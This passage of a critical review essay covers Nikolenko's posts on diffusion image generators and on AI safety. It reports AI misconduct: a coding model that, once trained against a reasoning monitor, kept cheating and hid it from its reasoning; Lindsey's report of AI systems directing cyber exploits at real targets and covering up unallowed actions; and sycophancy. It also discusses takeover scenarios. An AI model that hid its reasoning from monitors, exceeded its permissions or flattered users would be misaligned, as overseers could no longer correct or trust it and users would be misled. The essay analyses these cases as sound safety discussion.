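where z is fresh noise and σ controls how much of it enters. Nothing requires s to be t − 1. Suppose that a pixel has the value 1.0 at step 500 and the network predicts noise of 0.9. The estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.96 · 0.9) / 0.28, or about 0.49. With σ = 0, the value at step 250 is 0.72 · 0.49 + 0.69 · 0.9, or about 0.97, and the sampler has covered 250 steps with one run of the network.

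Nikolenko explains the gain differently in Part V, saying that DDPM approximates the noise between neighbouring steps, whereas DDIM approximates the noise mixed with the original image. But DDPM's network already predicts the noise mixed with the original, as its loss shows. Song and colleagues used the same trained network for both methods and changed only the sampling.

Nikolenko also reports speedups of 10 to 100 times "with insignificant loss in quality". Song and colleagues give the same range in the body of their paper but give 10 to 50 in the abstract, and their measurements better support the lower range. The table shows FID scores (lower is better) for DDIM with σ = 0 and for DDPM-style sampling with the same networks.

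| Steps | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | DDIM, CelebA faces | DDPM, CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 41.07 | 17.33 | 33.12 |
| 20 | 6.84 | 18.36 | 13.73 | 26.03 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 8.01 | 9.17 | 18.48 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 5.78 | 6.53 | 13.93 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 4.73 | 3.51 | 5.98 |

A tenfold speedup barely worsens the score on CIFAR-10 but nearly doubles it on faces. A hundredfold speedup more than triples the score on CIFAR-10 and raises it almost fivefold on faces. DDIM still has a very large advantage when the number of steps is small.

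With σ = 0 the process is also deterministic, so the starting noise determines the image and can serve as its latent code. Mixing two such codes gives plausible intermediate images. Nikolenko writes that DDPMs "could not do interpolations", which is too strong. Ho and colleagues added 500 steps of noise to two photographs of faces, mixed the results and denoised the mixture. Pose, hairstyle and expression changed smoothly, but glasses did not. However, the starting noise in DDPM is not a fixed code for an image, because the noise added during denoising makes every run different.

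### Stable Diffusion

While DDIM reduces the number of steps, Stable Diffusion reduces the computation each step needs. It is based on *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). They observe that most of the information in a digital image is detail that nobody sees. A diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. Training the strongest such models took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics card.

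Their solution is to train an autoencoder first and run the diffusion on its latent codes. The decoder then turns the finished code into an image in one pass. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 image with three colour values per pixel (786,432 numbers) as a 64 by 64 grid with four values per position (16,384 numbers). This 48-fold reduction helps explain why Nikolenko could tell readers of the overview that the model would run on an ordinary desktop computer with a reasonable graphics card.

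To test how far to compress images, Rombach and colleagues trained models on ImageNet that shrank each side of the image by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, giving each model the same computing budget. Factors of 1 and 2 made training slow, while 32 lost too much information. After two million training steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points better than the uncompressed one. VQ-GAN had needed a factor of 16 to keep its Transformer's sequences short. The diffusion network here is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and expands it again. Its computation grows more slowly with grid size than a Transformer's, so the autoencoder can compress less and keep more detail.

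The U-Net receives the prompt through cross-attention, a variant of the Transformer's attention. Each position in the U-Net's grid supplies a query, and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value, so a position where a hat is taking shape can draw mainly on the word "hat". The network does this in several layers at every denoising step.

Part VI has the heading "Diffusion models + VQ-GAN = Stable Diffusion" and says that the autoencoder is the VQ-GAN from part II. VQ-GAN uses a codebook, but the released Stable Diffusion model has none. Rombach and colleagues tried two kinds of autoencoder, one with a codebook and one with continuous codes and a slight KL penalty, as in a VAE. They used the continuous kind in their text-to-image model. *Improved Autoencoders*, a page from Stability AI, the company that promoted Stable Diffusion, labels the continuous version with a downsampling factor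 of 8 "as used in SD". Nikolenko is right that the autoencoder derives from VQ-GAN, since it keeps VQ-GAN's perceptual loss and discriminator, but his remark in part I that the VAE underlies Stable Diffusion is more accurate.

The error affects the plan of the series, because the codebook, the main subject of part II, is the only block that the finished model omits. Part VI leaves CLIP for the next heading, "Diffusion models + CLIP = DALL-E 2", but the first released versions of Stable Diffusion also used CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt.

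Because the two stages are separate, Stability AI could later retrain only the decoder, partly on pictures of people to improve faces, and users could swap in the new decoder without changing the diffusion model. The separation also limits image quality, since detail that the autoencoder cannot reproduce is lost however good the diffusion model is.

Part VI leaves out guidance, which does much of the work in getting a picture to match its prompt. Mikhailiuk, in *Generative AI for Image Synthesis*, a Cambridge lecture, describes the usual form. Training sometimes omits the prompt, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

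ε̂ = ε_without + s · (ε_with − ε_without)

At s = 1 this is ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values push the image further towards the prompt. Rombach and colleagues used guidance with s = 1.5 to cut their model's FID on captioned photographs from 23.31 to 12.63. That was close to the 12.24 scored by OpenAI's GLIDE, which had 6 billion parameters compared with their model's 1.45 billion.

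### DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 uses CLIP's latent space more directly. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, divide the task between two models. The prior takes a caption and generates a CLIP image embedding, that is, the vector that CLIP's encoder might have produced for a fitting picture. The decoder then generates a picture from that vector:

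p(image | caption) = p(image | embedding, caption) · p(embedding | caption)

The prior is useful because CLIP's text and image embeddings, though they share one space, are "not quite the same", as Nikolenko explains. The experiments of Ramesh and colleagues support this. When they gave the decoder a text embedding in place of an image embedding, the FID was 16.55, compared with 7.99 with a prior. The prior's advantage was much smaller over a decoder that they trained on text embeddings from the start. That decoder reached 9.16 without a prior, and human judges preferred the full system's pictures to its pictures only 57% of the time for realism and 53% for matching the caption.

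Nikolenko says that the text in DALL-E 2 "is not a condition" because it lies in the same latent space as the images. In fact, the prior receives both the caption and its CLIP embedding, and so can the decoder. Part VI describes only the prior as a diffusion model, but the decoder is one too, as Nikolenko had written in the overview. The decoder works on pixels and generates a 64 by 64 image, which two further diffusion models enlarge to 256 by 256 and then to 1024 by 1024.

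The image embedding makes new kinds of editing possible. The system can turn a photograph of a winter landscape into an autumn one by computing the difference between the text embeddings of the two descriptions and moving the image embedding in that direction. Ramesh and colleagues also used the decoder to examine CLIP. CLIP assigned a 99.98% probability to "iPod" for an image of an apple with a label reading "iPod." But the decoder generated apples and never an iPod from the same embedding, so the embedding still held the information that the classification missed.

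### Midjourney, fake photographs and illustrators

Nikolenko writes that most people in 2023 were using Midjourney rather than Stable Diffusion or DALL-E 2. Midjourney's developers had published no paper or code, and the best technical source he found was a Reddit comment about its first test versions. The comment mentions progressive distillation, which trains a new sampler to do several denoising steps in one. He warns that this information may be out of date.

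Part VI covers the disputes over AI art. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. Nikolenko sees no big new issue in such pictures, since a Photoshop expert could have made this one in a couple of hours. He is more worried about illustrators. He writes that he and his publishers already tend to choose generated pictures for a book over better but more expensive human work, and he expects the difference in quality to disappear.

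The two judgements are hard to reconcile. Generators make both fakes and illustrations cheaper to produce, but he treats the lower cost as decisive for illustrators and minor for fakes. He grants that generators can "scale this activity up", which is the main reason to worry about them. Ho and colleagues raised the same concern in 2020, noting that people had long made fake images by hand but that models like theirs make it easier.

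### Image generation since 2023

Stable Diffusion's design has lasted better than DALL-E 2's, which part VI also covers. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, most commercial systems, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3, moved to latent codes after Stable Diffusion's release. VQ-GAN's combination of losses is also still in use, although other ways of limiting the code have replaced the codebook.

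The diffusion process itself has changed more. *image generation models* gives a separate section to flow matching and rectified flows, which learn a velocity that carries noise to data. In the simplest version, a straight line connects a noise sample ε to an image x:

x_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · x

with t running from 0 to 1. The velocity along this line is x − ε, and the network learns to predict it from x_t and t. If a pixel starts at −1 and ends at 0.6, its velocity is 1.6 all the way. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. One step would be enough if the lines never crossed, but many lines pass through the same point, the network learns their average, and the resulting paths bend.

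Part V brings the reader close to this idea but leaves out Song and colleagues' observation that DDIM's deterministic step resembles a standard numerical method for solving a differential equation. Lecturers distinguish diffusion from flow matching in different ways, perhaps because the methods are so closely related. Mikhailiuk lists flow matching as still emerging and diffusion as the industry standard. A lecture at MIT (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3 as a case study of large-scale diffusion and describes it as flow matching in the latent space of a VAE, with 8 billion parameters and 50 sampling steps.

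Stable Diffusion 3 also replaces the U-Net with a Transformer, which treats patches of the latent grid as tokens, as some of CLIP's image encoders do with patches of a photograph. Readers who want to understand current generators therefore need another source on Transformers, because Nikolenko never wrote a post on them for the series.

Autoregressive generation has returned too. In the overview, Nikolenko dismissed purely autoregressive models as "way too slow" for large images, although he allowed that with modern architectures they might match the best. *Generative modelling in latent space* names xAI's Aurora and, apparently, OpenAI's GPT-4o as recent autoregressive image generators. Generating latent codes instead of pixels, as the first DALL-E did, largely removes his objection about speed. His argument in part II for discrete codes is weaker now, because researchers have since made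 autoregressive models work with continuous ones.

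## From the progress of 2023 to the dangers of AGI

By the time Nikolenko finished writing about image generators, language models had become the bigger news. In part VII he surveys the models of 2023 and asks when AI will reach human level, and in part VIII he asks what happens after that.

### The waves of 2023

Nikolenko tells the history of AI as a series of hype waves. Excitement after the Dartmouth seminar of 1956 ended in the "AI winter" of the 1970s and early 1980s. Hopes for deep neural networks later rose, then fell again, mostly because computers were too slow. Deep learning began to work in the mid-2000s, and that wave was still going when he wrote. Transformers started a new wave on top of it after 2017, and chatbots started another on top of that.

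Nikolenko traces the chatbots to a change in training. A plain language model only continues a text, so it may well answer a question with another question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT this way. Between February and April 2023, Microsoft released a search chatbot that called itself Sydney, Meta let anyone download its LLaMA model, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic, a company with a special interest in safety, launched Claude. With AutoGPT, developers also tried to make a language model plan and act towards a goal on its own.

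In September, Nikolenko noticed that the torrent had "slowed down somewhat", but no lull followed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress.

### When AGI would come

Nikolenko distrusts forecasts that extend trend lines, because somebody has to choose the line. His main example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which uses biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. He quotes about 10^24 computations for a brain's lifetime and about 10^52 for all of evolution. Cotra's estimate for evolution was actually about 10^41, so he overstates it by a factor of a hundred billion. This hardly hurts his argument, since he mentions the figure only to call it clearly too high, and 10^41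 would have served as well. But it does make the method look vaguer than it is, because his figures span 28 orders of magnitude instead of 17.

Nikolenko thinks that "all we really have are still expert surveys" for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In August 2022, 738 AI researchers gave a median of 2059 for a 50% chance of it, close to the 2061 of a similar survey in 2016. The forecasts are less consistent than these two figures suggest. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave a median of 2164 for the automation of all occupations, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. In a 2023 survey, the median for human-level AI moved to 2047.

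The other forecast he quotes is for a much earlier date. On 18 September 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 2032 for the first general AI. The system would have to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on several standard datasets. Nikolenko gives the forecast extra weight because the users "put their money where their mouths are", but Metaculus users compete for scores rather than bet money. He never explains the 27-year gap between the two medians. His summary, that forecasts are "not that different from earlier AI history", fits 2059 much better than 2032.

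Recent progress fits the earlier date better. In 2025, Todd guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. Progress on long software tasks also beat expectations, but by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. According to Todd, models had already passed three hours in April.

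None of these results is AGI, and forecasts of AGI remain matters of judgement. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, now expects it within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Company leaders are the only group Todd found slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives a date between 2028 and 2035, with the Metaculus median of 2032 near the middle. This calculation is rough because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

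### Slow and fast takeoff

Nikolenko also asks how AGI would arrive. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smarter than people designs a still smarter one, and so on until progress is too fast to follow. In a fast takeoff, this happens almost without warning once an AI can both act towards goals and improve itself. In a slow takeoff, AI visibly transforms the economy before the dangerous systems appear.

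Nikolenko writes that even the slow version leaves only a couple of years, or perhaps several months, between the visible transformation of society and superhuman AI. He doubts that a year would be enough to prepare "unless we start now". This seems right if alignment is a research problem, because nobody can schedule a discovery, but the argument depends on how long preparation takes, which he doesn't estimate.

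Later events make the economic warning look less reliable. Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 and saw none, even though AI had arguably passed human level in mathematics. A government that waited for growth figures would have seen little reason to act.

### Three levels of risk

In part VIII Nikolenko sorts the dangers into mundane, economic and existential. The mundane ones are those in the news, such as deepfakes, biased models and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its developers' rules). He expects people to solve these problems or get used to them. For example, trusted sources could sign their photographs cryptographically.

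The economic danger is that people may run out of useful work. Earlier machines destroyed jobs and created better ones, but Nikolenko points out that human labour has a minimum price because workers must eat. If AI becomes cheaper than that at everything an average person can do, retraining will not help. Yet he says he is not afraid of this, because such machines would also cure diseases and make most work unnecessary. He says little about who would own the machines, although people without wages would benefit only if someone shared the wealth with them.

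What does frighten him is the prospect of an entity smarter than people. He illustrates it with the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to produce paperclips. It begins by improving a factory and ends by converting the planet, after removing the humans who would have interfered. Nikolenko admits that the story sounds dumb, and supports it with three premises:

- Human values are too complex to write down as an objective, and a simplified objective often reaches its maximum at some extreme that nobody wanted.
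- Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources and with protection against being switched off. This is instrumental convergence.
- A system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so greater intelligence does not bring better goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.

He concludes from these that AGI "will soon take over the world". He borrows a comparison from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: people can't predict the moves in a game against a modern chess engine, but they can predict that the engine will win.

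### Whether the conclusion follows

The premises are plausible, but they do not establish his conclusion. Orthogonality means only that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, and gives no reason to think that it will. Instrumental convergence means that power is useful, but trying to seize it may still not be worthwhile. Similarly, money would help people do nearly everything they want to do, but few rob banks to get it. The argument requires an AI with a goal so far-reaching that controlling the planet would serve it, and a good enough chance of gaining that control.

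The meaning of AGI also shifts slightly between Nikolenko's premises and his conclusion. He defines AGI as AI at human level or above, but a chess engine is far above human level. A machine that only equalled a capable person would not beat humanity as surely as an engine beats an amateur. He also assumes a conflict by using chess, where one player can win only if the other loses. None of the three premises concerns speed, so the "soon" in his conclusion comes from the discussion of takeoff in part VII.

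The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow made a more formal criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. Such an agent is biased towards choices that preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open later. Gallow found no similar bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concluded that the result only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe. Nikolenko's claim in *AI Safety I* (2025) that nobody has disproved instrumental convergence is still fair, since Gallow confirms part of it. Developers also do not choose an AI's goals at random, and training on long, difficult tasks might well favour systems that gather resources. But the case for danger then has to rest on facts about training, and part VIII provides few of them.

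The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a very capable AI with a far-reaching and badly chosen goal would have reasons to take power. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will not have such a goal, so the research Nikolenko calls for is justified.

He goes on to answer four objections:

1. Einstein was brilliant and did not destroy the world. Nikolenko replies that human intelligence is not a natural limit. Energy and childbirth restrict the size of brains, and AI has gone well past people at chess and Go.
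2. An AI could stay locked inside a computer. But people had already given AutoGPT access to their email and the web, and an AI that is online can pay people or order goods.
3. Humanity has survived other dangerous inventions. It has, but engineers seldom make something safe at the first attempt, as Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster show, and AGI may not allow a second.
4. Developers could stop at GPT-4 or GPT-5. Nikolenko agrees that this would be a great solution but sees no way to enforce it, because graphics cards keep improving and no country wants to fall behind.

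Nikolenko's reply about the locked computer has held up best. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. Nikolenko's reply about stopping is the weakest, at least where he imagines AGI appearing on "a few GPUs thrown together in a garage". By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, which suggests that the leading developers are large companies that a government could find and inspect. Rivalry between countries is a better reason to doubt that AI development could be stopped.

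Nikolenko divides alignment into outer alignment, which means choosing an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained model to pursue that objective. He illustrates the difficulty of inner alignment with the "Waluigi effect", named after the evil counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. A model that behaves nicely might be nice, or it might be a double agent. He argues that the double agent is much more probable, because one bad act would expose it but no amount of good behaviour can rule it out.

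This is poor reasoning about probability. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and a double agent misbehaves in one reply out of ten. After 20 good replies, the probability that the model is nice is about 89%. Good behaviour provides no evidence only if the double agent never misbehaves while anyone is watching. That is the case to fear, but the argument gives no reason to think it is the likely one. Nikolenko adds that a double agent is easy to define once niceness is defined, because you only need to flip a bit. That extra step makes the double agent slightly more complicated than the nice model, so simplicity, if it matters here, favours niceness.

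### What changed in the safety posts

When Nikolenko returned to the subject in 2025, he called part VIII "AI Safety 0". In *AI Safety I* he keeps its three levels of risk and its paperclip example, and says that perceptions of the risk have not changed much. He also corrects, without comment, the date of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* from 2003 to 2014. Bostrom had published on the subject in 2003, which may explain the mistake in part VIII.

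The main difference is that he now writes mostly about research. In *AI Safety II*, subtitled *Goodharting and Reward Hacking*, he replaces the claim that values are too complex to specify with a more exact argument based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Pushing the measure higher does little harm if large gaps between it and the real goal are very rare, as with a Gaussian distribution, but if they are less rare, the highest scores may come from the gap rather than from progress toward the goal.

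One of his examples is a simulated recommender system. The viewer's taste drifts towards whatever the system has just shown, but the designer overestimates the weight of the original taste tenfold. Most settings that score well on the designer's measure are also good for the viewer, but those with the very highest scores are terrible, so a designer who tested a few ordinary settings would see nothing wrong. Nikolenko concludes that alignment is less about finding "one true objective" than about building measures that keep working when a system optimises for them, and replacing them when they fail. This programme is more practical than anything in part VIII.

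Nikolenko changed his mind most clearly about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. In 2023 he called its results "quite underwhelming", but in *AI Safety III: Interpretability* he writes of "genuine advances". Of these, he spends the most time on the sparse autoencoder. Unlike the autoencoders in part I of the series, it turns its input, a model's internal activity, into a much longer code in which only a few entries are active at a time. Many of the entries each correspond to a single recognisable concept. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they set it to an extreme value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

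Nikolenko cautions that sparse autoencoders capture only a small part of what happens in a large model, and that a model might learn to deceive interpretability tools. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which a second model read a coding model's written reasoning and caught 95% of its attempts to cheat, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the researchers trained the coding model to avoid being flagged by the monitor, it kept cheating almost as often and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

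By December 2026 those cautions looked better founded than his hope that Anthropic was on its way to explaining how Claude reasons. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to safety work that can help immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning will reveal less. Anthropic now builds monitors on tools that look inside a model, but these tools are not reliable enough to be its main defence. Nikolenko was right to drop the word "underwhelming", but researchers have made more progress in building useful tools than in fully explaining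 how models work.

### Common sense before agency

At the end of *AI Safety I*, Nikolenko concedes that language models don't fit an assumption behind the stories about genies and paperclips, which affects his whole case. Those stories depend on the idea that making a machine act is easier than making it understand what people mean. That was reasonable in the 2010s, when the famous systems were game players trained by pure trial and error. But language models acquired common sense first, and developers were then "scrambling to add at least some agency". He calls this a much better position for anyone worried about a hostile takeover.

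It is also a bigger concession than he seems to notice. If a model understands an ordinary request, nobody has to write human values down as a formula, and the premise that those values can't be specified loses much of its force. The argument then depends mostly on inner alignment, since a model can understand what people want and still do something else.

Nikolenko nevertheless concludes that "the pessimistic side still wins", because developers had returned to trial and error to train the new reasoning models, which makes Goodhart's law a problem again, and because capabilities were improving much faster than safety. Both are still good reasons, but his evidence that agents were weak is out of date. He wrote in 2025 that they were "still struggling with operating a web browser", and by late 2026 Lindsey was investigating agents that had attacked real computer systems. He is right that common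 sense came before agency, but the reassurance he drew from that gap lasted less than two years.

Nikolenko uses sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show why progress on safety is slow. Sycophancy comes partly from RLHF, because the people who rate replies prefer ones that match their own views. One group of researchers traced it to about 4% of a model's attention heads and greatly reduced it by retraining only those heads. Yet when Stanford researchers challenged leading models' answers on mathematics and medicine, they classified 58% of the responses as sycophantic.

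The 58% includes the 43.5% of responses in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one and the 14.5% in which it changed a right answer to a wrong one. So three quarters of the changes improved the answer, and some of those may have come from rechecking rather than sycophancy. But Nikolenko's remark that users can bully models into a wrong answer almost 15% of the time may understate the harm, because only answers that start out right can be changed to wrong ones. If half of the first answers were right, the models changed 29% of those to wrong ones.

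Nikolenko notes that sycophancy is a single fault that has become a research field of its own, and that nobody has a complete list of the other faults. He reasonably concludes that safe AGI will need a more general method than fixing faults one by one, though he does not have one.

### Truth Terminal

In *AI Safety IV*, subtitled *Sparks of Misalignment*, Nikolenko collects laboratory cases in which language models deceived people or concealed what they had learned to do. He then looks for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. (He dates Sydney's threats to 2022, though in part VII he had correctly dated the chatbot to February 2023.) He considers the most important case to be Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X.

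Andy Ayrey made Truth Terminal by training a Llama model on surreal, meme-filled conversations between copies of Claude. Its Twitter account began posting in June 2024 and by early July was promoting a joke religion based on an old shock image. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000. In October it endorsed a new cryptocurrency named after the joke, and the coin's total value passed $1 billion. Nikolenko takes this as real-world proof of instrumental convergence, in which a model seeks money and influence to spread its message. He also sees it as a sleeper agent, a model whose hidden behaviour waits for a trigger.

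His evidence supports much less than that. He admits that he takes most of the story from an anonymous post. He says that the model's methods "emerged entirely from its own reasoning", but he quotes no reasoning in which it chose money as a means to an end. A model trained on memes that simply kept posting memes would have left much the same record, and human traders pushed up the price of the coin. He describes the $50,000 as an investment that grew to more than $55 million, but he doesn't show that the model ever invested it. He infers a sleeper agent's trigger from the change of topic in July, yet he also says that the model took its mission from its training data. If the joke was already in the data, it could have surfaced without a trigger.
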